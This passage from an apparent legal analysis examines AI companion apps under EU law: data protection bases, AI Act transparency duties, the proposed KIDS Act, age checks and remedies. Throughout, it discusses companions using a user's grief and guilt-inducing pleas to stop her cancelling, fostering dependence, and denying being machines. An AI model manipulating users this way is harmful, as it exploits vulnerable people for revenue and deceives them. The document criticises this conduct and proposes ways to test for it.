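| Inferring a disorder | Consent | Explicit consent | Whether it told her about inferences and shows them to her |
| Recognising a crisis and offering a helpline | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent, unless she is incapable of giving it and her life is at risk | Whether sales staff or software can use the same signal |
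| Training the model | Legitimate interests, with filtering and an opt-out; or consent | Explicit consent, or leave it out | Whether refusal changes her service, and when training starts |
| Choosing advertisements, such as for sleep drops | Consent | Explicit consent | Whether she could refuse and keep the app |
| Choosing words that will stop her from cancelling | None that is realistic | None that is realistic | Whether the cancellation message drew on her stored notes |

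The last purpose fails because the company couldn't describe it honestly and still expect it to work. The contract doesn't require it, a user wouldn't reasonably expect it, and to get valid consent the company would have to tell her that the app would use her grief to keep her subscribed. If the plea was a fixed sentence that used none of her data, this row doesn't apply, and she has to rely on consumer law.

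The facts don't show what Lena saw when she signed up. If she ticked one box for the terms and the privacy policy, the company can rely on the contract for ordinary replies and perhaps for ordinary memories, but it has no valid basis for keeping the record of her panic attacks, even if the character used it only to be kind. Her complaint about this record is probably stronger than the ones about the plea, because she wouldn't have to show that the record harmed her, that it influenced her renewal or that she belongs to a vulnerable group.

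If the company asked the user a clear, separate question about health and she said yes, it may keep the record for the purposes it named. An assessor would then consider the training data and the saved inferences, which a question about conversation doesn't cover. Reminding her that she was talking to a machine wouldn't extend her consent to them, because it doesn't explain what happens to her words. For a user under 16, or under a lower age set by national law, the company would generally need a parent's agreement wherever it relied on consent.

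## Whether telling users they are talking to a machine is enough

The duty in Article 50(1) of the AI Act concerns whether Lena knows that a machine is answering her, and a single line of text can often satisfy it. That line prevents users from being deceived into thinking a companion is human, but many people become attached to companions without ever having believed that.

### Who must tell whom, and when

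The provider must design its system to inform people that they are interacting with AI. Lena's company can't pass this duty on to the firm that supplies its language model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions among the systems covered. Like the guidelines on prohibited practices, they don't bind courts.

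Users must be told that they are talking to a machine by the first interaction at the latest, in a form that they will notice and can tell apart from the rest of the screen. A chatbot that introduces itself as AI meets this standard, but a sentence that appears only in the terms of use, a vague word such as "assistant" or a technical remark that the system "uses LLMs" does not.

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, including to apps that were already on the market. The Digital Omnibus delayed only the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI-generated text, pictures and sound so that software can detect their origin. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so both duties now apply in full. Enforcement powers also took effect on 2 August, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

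If Lena subscribed in the spring, the company did not yet owe her a notice under Article 50(1), but consumer law may already have required one. The European Commission considers that the use of AI can be an essential characteristic of a companion app, and a trader must disclose essential characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract.

### When the machine is obvious

A provider does not have to tell users they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to the average user, a figure modelled on consumer law's average consumer. Someone who has chosen her companion's face and temperament from a menu can hardly think it is a person. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, warned that this exception could remove the duty to inform users where the emotional risks are greatest.

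The Commission's guidelines mostly close this gap. To rely on the exception, the provider must show that an average member of its foreseeable audience would have almost no doubt that they are talking to a machine, and it isn't enough that people generally know chatbots exist. If older people, disabled people or children can use the app, the provider can't rely on the exception at all. A court might find this too strict for an adults-only app whose users build their own characters, but a company that left out the one-line notice on that basis would be taking a considerable risk.

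### Reminders and characters that deny being machines

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission makes an exception for riskier settings. It names AI companions because their users may form attachments or dependencies, and says that periodic reminders and "context-aware disclosures" are likely to be necessary, though it doesn't specify how often reminders should appear. The Act mentions only the first interaction, so a company could argue that the Commission has added a duty that isn't in the Act.

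New York's law sets one of the fixed schedules that Frei and Sparzynski discuss. It requires a notice at the start and then at least every three hours of continuing use. Lena, who chats for two hours a night, would see only the notice at the start.

The system must also disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks, or when the conversation suggests that she is confused about this. On the Commission's reading, a small notice under the text box, like the one beneath Character.AI's "therapist", doesn't excuse a character that claims to be human when asked.

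Role play is difficult because a user may put that question to a fictional sea captain and want the captain's answer. The passage has no exception for fiction, but a label outside the character's speech could presumably satisfy it without ruining the scene. An assessor should ask the question in ordinary chats, during a romance and after a distressed message, since a model's answer may differ between them.

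### Reading a mood from text

Article 50(3) requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system to tell people that the system is operating, but not why. The company that runs Lena's app is probably a deployer as well as a provider. But the Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. A message about a racing heart is not biometric data. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets the definition as covering emotion inferred from how someone types, but not from the content of a text.

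The odd result is that a company must tell users that its companion detects sadness in their voices, but not that it infers sadness from messages like "I can't stop crying", which are much better evidence. A voice app might even avoid the duty by converting speech to text and analysing only the words. Data protection law partly fills this gap, because the company still has to tell Lena about any conclusions it stores about her mood.

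### What disclosure cures

Disclosure corrects a false belief and leaves the choice with the user. Someone who thinks a human is typing may stay up to answer out of politeness, or value the sympathy because she assumes it takes the other person some effort. Once she knows the truth, she can decide how far to trust the replies, and adults who want an AI companion can still have one.

Experimental evidence supports requiring companies to tell users, at a minimum, that they are talking to a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which German university students exchanged answers to set questions for 15 minutes, using a method designed to make strangers feel close. The replies they received had all been written in advance, either by other students or by Google's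 PaLM 2 model writing as fictional students. When the questions were personal and participants believed that every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI (4.48 on the closeness measure) than to the real people (3.85).

The researchers then tested the effect of the label on 334 participants. They told some that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the replies. Average closeness afterwards was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label. The label explained about 1.5% of the variation in closeness between people.

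Closeness also rose during conversations with a correctly labelled AI, by 1.02 points (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.28). Across human and AI partners, it rose by 1.03 points under the AI label and 1.21 under the human label. More than half of the final gap in closeness between the two labels therefore seems to have existed before the first question, presumably because participants had already read whom they would be talking to. They wrote about 8% less to a partner labelled as AI, but the share of their writing that was personal did not differ significantly.

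The label lowered people's expectations but did little to stop the bond from forming. However, the study tested only one short chat and excluded people with mental health problems, so it can't show how a notice affects a bereaved woman in her sixth week of using a companion.

### Attachment without illusion

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial comes closer to Lena's situation. Its participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot, yet the relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including feeling understood and wanting to discuss problems with the AI. People were also quite comfortable sharing personal information with all the versions, even the distant ones (68 out of 100 on average). The trial doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because it had no group that believed it was talking to humans, but it shows that design can deepen attachment in people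 who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

When the companion app Soulmate closed, the researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of its users, many of them in deep grief. She told Scientific American that they knew the chatbot wasn't a real person but considered their feelings about the connection real. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that users of Replika and heavy users of ChatGPT were also deeply attached to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had human qualities such as sentience.

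Disclosure sometimes fails to convince users that they are talking to a machine. Krook cites a 2020 experiment in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after the researchers had explicitly identified it as a chatbot. He also cites growing evidence that labels can increase users' trust in a system.

This matters for Article 5 because manipulation can work on people who are aware of it, as the Commission accepts in paragraph 68 of its guidelines on prohibited practices. Telling Lena that she is talking to software therefore doesn't settle whether the app manipulated her. The transparency guidelines add that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system lawful under the rest of the Act.

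A notice still helps the company, because it makes it harder for a user to claim that she took the character for a person, and it counts as one precaution against incidental manipulation. But a notice that reads "this is an AI" does not explain how weeks of mirroring may affect her.

### When a reminder may hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper of February 2026 that repeated notices could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could therefore encourage the closeness it is supposed to limit. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone, and they fear that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

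This argument draws on other research, not on a test of reminders. The part about sadness has some support. A participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because it seemed to her that she had no one else. She apparently felt this without any reminder, which suggests that a badly timed reminder could deepen such sadness but doesn't show how often it would. No published experiment seems to have sent companion users repeated reminders and measured their distress.

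Researchers disagree about when to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and the disagreement is hard to settle. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, so that they don't spoil other conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be most harmful in those emotional or intimate conversations. The Commission's guidelines are closer to the first view, since they mention emotional distress as a reason for reminders, but they leave the provider some choice about when to give them.

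*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) instead proposes showing a notice when a conversation moves from help with a task to emotional support. This would suit general assistants, whose users may not have been looking for a confidant. The software would have to detect emotional talk to send the notice, which creates a privacy problem.

The safest times for Lena's app to remind her that it is a machine are probably at the start of each session, when she is making a decision about money, and whenever she asks. If she writes at 3 a.m. that her heart is racing, the app should help her reach a person before reminding her that it isn't one.

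### Stronger notices

A notice could also deny that the character has feelings. North Carolina's proposed SB624 would make companions disclose that they are statistical models, are not sentient and don't experience emotions such as love. This disclosure would directly contradict a message such as "I'll be lonely without you". A company might prefer to write that it has no evidence that the character has feelings, which is easier to defend than a flat denial and just as useful to the customer.

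Telling users that a companion is a machine doesn't stop the character from talking like a person. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants said they felt responsible for their companions' well-being because the companions frequently expressed needs. One companion constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. Rauh and colleagues observe that Replika's "diary" also helps create the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. A one-sentence notice at sign-up is unlikely to counteract this. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that the character never express neediness, jealousy or distress when a user leaves, a rule that would help Lena more than any notice.

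Disclosing the commercial purpose would give a user a reason to distrust a companion's plea to stay. The UCPD already treats hidden commercial intent as potentially misleading, so this notice has a firmer legal basis than one saying the companion has no feelings. It has to appear beside the offer or the cancel button, because few people will remember in their sixth week of use how the company said it makes money.

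Users can most easily act on a notice about memory, if it links to a page where they can delete what the app has stored. Article 50 doesn't require this notice, but data protection law requires much of the same information. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, an app can deepen a user's bond with it by remembering personal details, which is also worth telling users.

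### A new notice for Lena's app

Suppose the app now shows only the words "AI companion" under the character's name. Before the first message, the company could show this instead:

> You're chatting with an AI system, not a person. It may write that it cares about you or misses you, but we have no evidence that it feels anything. It tends to match your mood and remember personal details, which can make you feel understood and keep you chatting for longer. You can turn off both the mood matching and the memory. We earn money when you renew. The app saves notes on what you tell it and what it concludes about you. You can read, correct or delete these notes here.

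Later sessions would open with a short version of the notice. The cancellation screen would give the date the subscription ends and add, "The AI won't be hurt if you leave."

| Legal problem | Effect of the new notice |
|---|---|
| Article 50(1) of the AI Act | Solved, if the character also answers truthfully when asked |
| False claims about feelings | Largely solved, if the character stops making them |
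| Manipulative technique under Article 5 | Reduced for mirroring, which the company now explains; a guilt-inducing plea could still work |
| Significant harm under Article 5 | Unchanged, since an informed user can still lose sleep and friends |
| Undue influence on her renewal | Reduced by the new cancellation screen; solved only if the pleas stop |
| Consent to store her panic attacks | Not solved, because reading a notice isn't explicit consent |

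The notice could also count against a company that kept the plea. The company would have told every customer that it had no evidence that the character had feelings, so it would struggle to explain why the character mentioned its loneliness just as Lena was about to stop paying.

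## Applying the rules to children and teenagers

A notice on a cancellation screen only helps a reader who can weigh it against her own feelings. Lena is 34 and may be able to do that. If she were 14, her age alone could make her legally vulnerable, so she might not need some of the arguments that were hard to make as an adult. Other arguments would depend on whether the company knew her age or should have found out.

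### Children under present law

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act covers vulnerability due to age, so a child's lawyer doesn't have to argue about whether loneliness counts or identify a manipulative technique. In paragraph 116 of its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gives the example of anthropomorphic AI systems that simulate emotional responses to children and foster unhealthy attachment, which is close to what a companion does. The ban's other conditions still apply. The example helps most with proving exploitation and less with proving harm, because it gives no measure of when an attachment becomes unhealthy.

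Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which a child can consent to data processing without a parent. The age is 16, but member states can set a lower one, down to 13. It is 16 in Germany, 15 in France, 14 in Austria and Italy, and 13 in Belgium. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this, taking account of the available technology.

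Article 8 applies only where the company relies on consent to process data, so it doesn't cover processing data to generate replies when the company relies on its contract with the user instead. National law decides whether a 14-year-old can make that contract. Article 8 also covers only services offered directly to a child. A company can avoid it by excluding children in its terms, but then has to explain why children can still use the service.

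Article 28 of the Digital Services Act places a broader duty on platforms that minors can use. They must take proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, as *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains. Micro and small enterprises are exempt. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission recommends measures such as private accounts by default, and warns that chatbots and companions built into platforms may worsen existing risks to minors. The Commission has opened formal proceedings against Snapchat over Article 28.

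General assistants, like stand-alone companions, don't fit well into the DSA's categories. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission considers that ChatGPT meets the definition of an online search engine and has designated it as a very large one. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks to minors, but Article 28 applies only to platforms. CCDH wants the EU to add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category when it reviews the Act in 2027.

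### What the KIDS Act would require

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would put duties on chatbots whether or not they are part of a platform. It defines two kinds, the AI companion and the general conversational chatbot. Roeingh finds the boundaries between them hard to predict, but notes that the distinction has little legal significance because the same duties apply to both. Article 14 would apply to either kind if minors can access it.

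Under Article 14(1)(a), providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Because the test is likelihood, an authority could act before any child had become dependent. It also wouldn't need to show the significant harm that the AI Act's bans require.

Article 14(1)(b) would by default bar a system from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, or its analysis of them, in later ones, unless this is necessary for safety. The reason given in Recital 32 is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

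Providers would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterwards. A chatbot embedded in a social network, video service or game could not start automatically or appear prominently, and the platform could not encourage minors to use it. Snapchat would presumably have to move My AI from the top of teenagers' chat lists.

These duties would apply unless the provider had confirmed, through an age check, that the user was over 18. Adults such as Lena, who is 34, would therefore have to prove their age or use a version of the app that doesn't remember them.

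Access rules would be looser for companions than for social media. Children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing services. At 13 and 14 they could have a limited account that a parent sets up and supervises, and from 15 they could open one alone. Chatbots would have no minimum age, but children under 13 could use them only through parental tools, so a 14-year-old could apparently start using a companion without a parent.

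The European Parliament (2025) had asked for more than the Commission proposed. Its resolution called for a minimum age of 16 for both companions and social media, with parental consent allowed from 13, and described minors as more vulnerable to companions because their cognitive abilities are still developing. The Commission's proposal is closer to an expert report that the Commission had ordered. According to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), that report opposes unsupervised access to companions below 13. Galissaire accepts that there may be good reasons to treat social media and chatbots differently, but wants evidence for them.

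According to LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and the Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days. He describes both in connection with very large platforms. Stand-alone companions would instead come under the AI Act's supervisory system, so the 90-day deadline may not apply to complaints about them.

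Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on any of this. The Commission spent the autumn collecting comments, as it announced in *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Giufrè (2026) reports in *Europe wants one rulebook for kids online. Who’s helping write it?* that a growing number of countries want their own restrictions on social media, and that the Commission is asking them to wait for the EU-wide rules.

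### The French survey and the scope of the proposal

A rule that covered only AI companions would miss many of the children who confide in chatbots. The best recent European figures come from a YouGov survey for the think tank interface, which Galissaire describes. In late June 2026, YouGov questioned 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children that age. It asked about general chatbots, companions, AI built into social media, and voice assistants.

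Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but according to the parents only 26% did. In the same age group, 23% regularly used AI built into social media and 16% AI companions, although most of these services' terms set a minimum age of 13.

Of the companion users, 59% also said they spent more time on companions than they would like, compared with 57% for AI in social media and 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire reports that 92% of those who used generative AI felt this way about at least one of the tools. The 92% figure does not show the extent of overuse, because it includes both children who regret an hour with one tool and children who regret every evening with all of them. These answers do not establish that a child is addicted.

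Half of the regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all children surveyed. This may be because unhappy children are more likely to seek out a companion.

The survey supports the decision to cover general and embedded chatbots, since young children use both more than they use companions. Other evidence also supports it. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, criticises the British government's plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s because teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant, not a romantic partner. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship.

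The survey gives weaker support to the proposal's reliance on parents. Only 32% of the parents felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of AI, and 42% said they had no support at all. Parents also won't set controls on a chatbot if they don't know their child uses it.

Broad scope also makes some useful services worse. Teenagers mostly use generative AI to find information, save time and do schoolwork, and 89% of those familiar with it saw at least one benefit. A maths tutor that forgot every evening which equations a pupil got wrong would teach less well without being any safer. Parliament could allow a general chatbot to remember schoolwork, but the software would then have to separate it from what a child confides, and a child may well mention both in one sentence.

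### Telling attachment from dependence in advance

Article 14(1)(a) requires a provider to predict a relationship before it forms. A child may return to the same character every day, confide in it and feel better, with no obvious harm. Roeingh writes that the grey area begins when use turns into reliance, for example if the character acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. He adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

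His examples are useful because they mix the child's reliance on the app with the product's own behaviour. Reliance takes months to appear, but a provider can test before release whether the character acts hurt when a child leaves. It could run thousands of simulated conversations in which a young user says goodnight, mentions a plan to see a friend or says that nobody else understands her. Two people could then code the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit of goodbyes. A provider that found pleas in 20% of the replies would struggle to argue that it had avoided behaviour likely to create dependence.

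Roeingh worries that Article 14 doesn't expressly address model training, where much of this behaviour originates. The gap may be smaller than he suggests, because the article covers the system's behaviour. A provider is therefore responsible for a clingy reply however the model learned it.

An AI companion that passes such tests could still make some children dependent through its constant warmth and availability. To find out, the provider needs to study real users. Before a general release, it could run a trial over several months with the agreement of teenagers and their parents, randomly assigning each teenager a warmer or a plainer version. It would measure their sleep, their time with friends and how hard they find it to stop using the companion. Kirk and colleagues' trial was similar but included only adults. An ethics committee would rightly refuse to let anyone test the worst designs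 on children, so the trial could compare only versions that already seemed reasonably safe.

The other limitation of trials is their size. If none of 300 teenagers in a trial became dependent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 of an app's one million young users would become dependent.

A provider's most informative evidence would therefore come from monitoring the app after release. The provider could report how many minors use the app for over two hours a day, how much of that use is after midnight, how these figures change with how long users have been members, and what users say about their offline friendships in short surveys. A provider that sees heavy use grow month after month has a reason to change the design, even though heavy use isn't the same as dependence.

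This makes the exemption for small firms hard to defend. EU law generally treats a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company with so few staff can reach a very large number of children by renting a language model, so any exemption should depend on the number of users rather than employees. Lighter monitoring, with a few standard figures each quarter, would cost small firms little.

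### Memory and a suicidal disclosure

Suppose a boy tells an AI companion on Monday that he has thought about killing himself, and on Tuesday writes that he has given his guitar to his brother. A system that stores Monday's message can recognise the gift as a possible warning sign, while one that doesn't may praise him for his generosity. But the memory that could protect the boy also makes the companion seem to know him, which Roeingh calls the memory paradox.

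Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults found little evidence that memory causes attachment. Privacy is a stronger reason for the default in Article 14(1)(b), because a record of what a child has confided over a year is sensitive whether or not it makes her more attached.

The safety exception is easiest to apply if the provider keeps safety records separate from the character's ordinary memory. The ordinary memory, which would store details about songs, pets and arguments, would stay off. A safety record would hold a brief entry, such as the date and "mentioned suicidal thoughts", which the system would consult only when deciding how to respond to possible danger. The entry would expire after some months, and the character could not use it to seem closer to the boy. It would still be health data, so the company would need a legal ground under the GDPR for keeping it.

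This arrangement is weak because the software must predict which messages will matter later, and it must read every child's messages to find those few. Take a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of suicidal disclosures and wrongly flags 2% of other conversations. If one conversation in a thousand contains a disclosure, about 21 of every 22 flags will be wrong. Each wrong flag puts a false note about suicide on a child's record. A second check before anything is stored would reduce these errors, but it would also miss some children who need help.

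To show that its exception works, a provider could enter disclosures in test accounts and return to those accounts a day, a week and a month later. It would report how often the system took the disclosure into account when a later message suggested danger, how often it wrongly created a record, and how often the disclosure came up in an unrelated chat. If a test character brings up Monday's conversation to persuade the boy to stay online, the provider is using a safety record to build attachment.

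Two parts of the rule need clearer drafting. "By default" implies that someone can switch ordinary memory on, and a child who is already attached to the companion is the most likely to want this. If the child alone can change the setting, the rule gives her little protection. The ban also applies to "later" conversations, but many companions keep a single thread that never ends. A company could argue that a six-month thread is one conversation and keep sending the model everything that fits in its context window. A rule that a new conversation begins after, say, six hours of silence would stop this.

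### How age checks work and how they fail

Almost everything above depends on knowing who is a child. Methods of finding out are called age assurance. With self-declaration, a user types in a date of birth. Age estimation infers an age from a face, a voice or behaviour. Age verification uses a reliable record such as an identity card.

Self-declaration of age stops only children who answer honestly. Olunrewaju reports in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that most companion services set a minimum age of 13 in their terms but remain widely accessible to children. Two of the three apps in the persona test accepted a false age on the second try. In its guidelines on Article 28, the European Commission doesn't accept self-declaration as an adequate age check.

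Age estimation works poorly near the age limit. An estimate from a face can easily be wrong by two or three years, which doesn't matter for a 40-year-old but makes many 16-year-olds look like adults. A company can allow for this by asking anyone with an estimated age below 21 for a document. That keeps out more children, but many young adults then have to show a document too. Estimation can hardly tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, and the KIDS Act's rule on parental tools stops at age 13.

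Verification is more accurate but raises more privacy concerns. The Commission's answer is an open-source tool, the EU Age Verification Solution, which LaCasse says it expects to release by the end of 2026. The user proves her age once, and an app on her phone can then confirm to other services that she is over the age limit without giving her name or date of birth.

Such a credential proves that its owner is an adult but can't show who is using the device, so a child can use a parent's tablet or an older brother's account. A child may also connect through a foreign server to a version of the app without age checks. LaCasse reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner found teenagers getting around that country's social media ban fairly easily.

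A companion can identify some of these children later, because they talk about their lives. A user who complains about her form teacher and has to be in bed by nine is probably not an adult. Of the three tested apps, only Replika reacted to such hints. But looking for hints means profiling every user, and some adults, such as teachers, also talk about school. The fairest response to a strong hint is to ask for another age check and use the child settings in the meantime.

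### Reactions to the proposal

The Commission presents the KIDS Act as shifting the burden of proof to platforms. LaCasse quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that platforms must now "show they are safe by design". Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Article 14 doesn't go that far, since a friendly character would remain lawful if the friendship it simulates isn't likely to make children dependent.

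The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to put companions and general chatbots under one set of rules. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants the protections to be clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable. Independent verification deserves the most attention, because without it the provider designs the test for dependence, runs it and reports the result. LaCasse describes independent audits only for very large platforms, and many companions are not on such platforms.

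Child-safety groups are also broadly in favour. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, calls the proposal a necessary step. Its Danish member Børns Vilkår warns of an "attachment economy" that exploits children's need for connection. Children are more divided. In an April survey of almost 5,000 children, 48% called for rules on addictive design (European Commission, *Commission survey shows children want better rules to ensure digital fairness*, 2026).

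The industry association CCIA Europe objects to the age checks. Its senior vice president, Daniel Friedlaender, told Reuters that collecting identity data and linking children to their guardians would attract cybercriminals, and that the act duplicates other laws. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, also worries about privacy and says age verification is no "silver bullet". The privacy concern is strong if every app collects passports and much weaker if apps receive only a yes or no from a separate tool, although linking a child to a guardian is harder without names.

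The complaint about duplication is somewhat valid for social networks, which would have to follow several laws for the same feature, but much less so for stand-alone companions, which have no child-specific design rules today. The industry dislikes 27 sets of national rules even more. In CCIA's *Prioritise completing the EU KIDS Act over pursuit of national measures*, trade associations urge member states to finish the EU law first. In an opinion piece, Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies whose services aren't aimed at children could face new duties too. Extending duties to companions that children use anyway is much of the law's purpose.

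### If Lena were 14

Suppose the bereaved user is 14. She gave a false year of birth, and the app asked for nothing else. She paid the €70 with birthday money. The other facts are the same.

| Issue | Present law | KIDS Act as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | Helps the company argue that it didn't know her age | Proves nothing, so the child settings stay on |
| Nightly use and the plea | Covered by Article 5(1)(b), if the app exploited her age and significant harm is at least likely | Breach of Article 14(1)(a) if the design was likely to create dependence |
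| Renewal | Judged by its effect on an average 14-year-old, if the company could foresee such users | Consumer law still applies |
| Stored record of panic attacks | Needs explicit consent, and where she is below the national age a parent's agreement | Off by default in later chats, except where safety requires it |

Her case under the AI Act is much stronger than the adult's. Her age is a listed vulnerability, and on the Commission's reading the dependency itself can count as harm. The sleep she loses on school nights adds to that harm. Exploitation is harder to show, because the company would say that it sends everyone the same message and thought she was an adult. That defence would be hard to believe if its software had saved "has a maths test on Friday".

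Consumer law also helps a 14-year-old user, because a court can ask how an average 14-year-old would react to a companion's emotional plea. She has no experiment to cite as evidence of that reaction, because De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults. The blacklist in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. "Ask your dad to renew so we can stay together" would probably break that rule if a court treated the message as an advertisement. The rule probably wouldn't cover "I'll be lonely without you", because that message doesn't ask her to buy anything.

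The €70 may be the easiest thing to recover, depending on where she lives. In Germany, a 14-year-old's contract generally needs a parent's approval, unless she pays in full with money she was free to spend. Birthday money may well qualify, so her parents should ask who gave it to her and what for.

Under the KIDS Act, her false age would matter far less. The app would have to treat her as a minor from the first evening, because a typed date of birth isn't an age check. It could not bring up her grief in later chats to seem close to her, and the plea would be strong evidence of a design likely to create dependence. If she had passed an age check with her mother's phone, the company would have a reasonable defence for the first weeks, but that defence would weaken once she started writing about her teachers.

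## Proving a breach and getting a remedy

The parents of 14-year-old Lena could have good arguments under three laws and still not know where to take them, because several authorities and courts each deal with part of the problem. Only some of these routes can get the user money, and those usually require her to prove more.

| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
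| AI Act complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Grounds for suspicion; the authority has to establish the breach | A fine, or changes to the app or its removal from the market; nothing for the user |
| Data protection complaint | The person whose data it is, or a non-profit acting for her | Unlawful use of data, but no harm | Orders to stop, correct or erase; a fine |
| Data protection damages | The same person, in court | A breach, actual damage and a causal link | Compensation, often small |
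| Consumer enforcement | A national authority; a consumer can also sue for her own remedy | An unfair practice, usually with a likely effect on a transactional decision | An order to stop and a fine; for the consumer, compensation, a price reduction or the end of the contract |
| Collective action | A body that a member state has approved, usually a consumer organisation | A breach that harms or may harm consumers as a group; for compensation, also their losses | An order to stop; refunds or compensation for the group |
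| Product liability claim | The injured person, or someone acting for her | A defect, a listed type of damage and a causal link, but no fault | Compensation for the injury and the losses that follow from it |

### What the routes demand in practice

A complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act takes little more than a letter, and the sender doesn't have to be a user. But the market surveillance authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, so the complainant has no clear right to a decision. The authority can demand technical documents and buy the product under a cover identity. If the case has effects in other countries, it must inform the European Commission and the other national authorities, and the Commission may end up deciding whether the practice is prohibited.

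Data protection complaints are free and give the user a stronger position. She can go to court if the authority hasn't told her within three months how her complaint is progressing. To get damages, she has to sue the company. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't automatically entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious to qualify. Distress about a stored record of panic attacks can therefore count if she proves it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be enough for someone who had only lost control of her data in a leak at Facebook. That amount would cover few hours of a lawyer's time.

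Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, sue on behalf of consumers whose losses are too small to sue over individually. It covers breaches of the AI Act, the GDPR and the UCPD, among other laws. To stop a practice, the body needs neither individual users' permission nor proof that anyone lost money. For refunds, member states choose whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live in another country must always opt in. The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the body can use an authority's final decision against the company as evidence. However, users can't start such an action themselves, and consumer organisations have limited budgets. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want the EU to strengthen this route and support it with audits and reporting duties. BEUC has an interest because its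 members would bring some of these actions, but the recommendation is sensible for a product that costs €70 a year.

### The fine for a company with a €40 million turnover

The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the company behind Lena's app had a turnover of €40 million last year, 7% would be €2.8 million, so the maximum fine would be €35 million, or seven eighths of its turnover.

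For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99(6) applies the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. If the company qualifies, its ceiling falls to €2.8 million. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), takes the definition of these enterprises from a 2003 recommendation. They have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A company that belongs to a larger group generally has to count the group's staff and finances too.

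A company with 300 staff is too big for that rule but may be a "small mid-cap", which the Council of the European Union describes as a company with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives small mid-caps the lower figure for most breaches but not for breaches of Article 5.

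| Breach by a company with €40 million turnover | Percentage of turnover | Fixed amount | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5, with 100 staff | €2.8 million | €35 million | €2.8 million |
| AI Act, Article 5, with 300 staff | €2.8 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| GDPR, no valid legal basis, any number of staff | €1.6 million | €20 million | €20 million |

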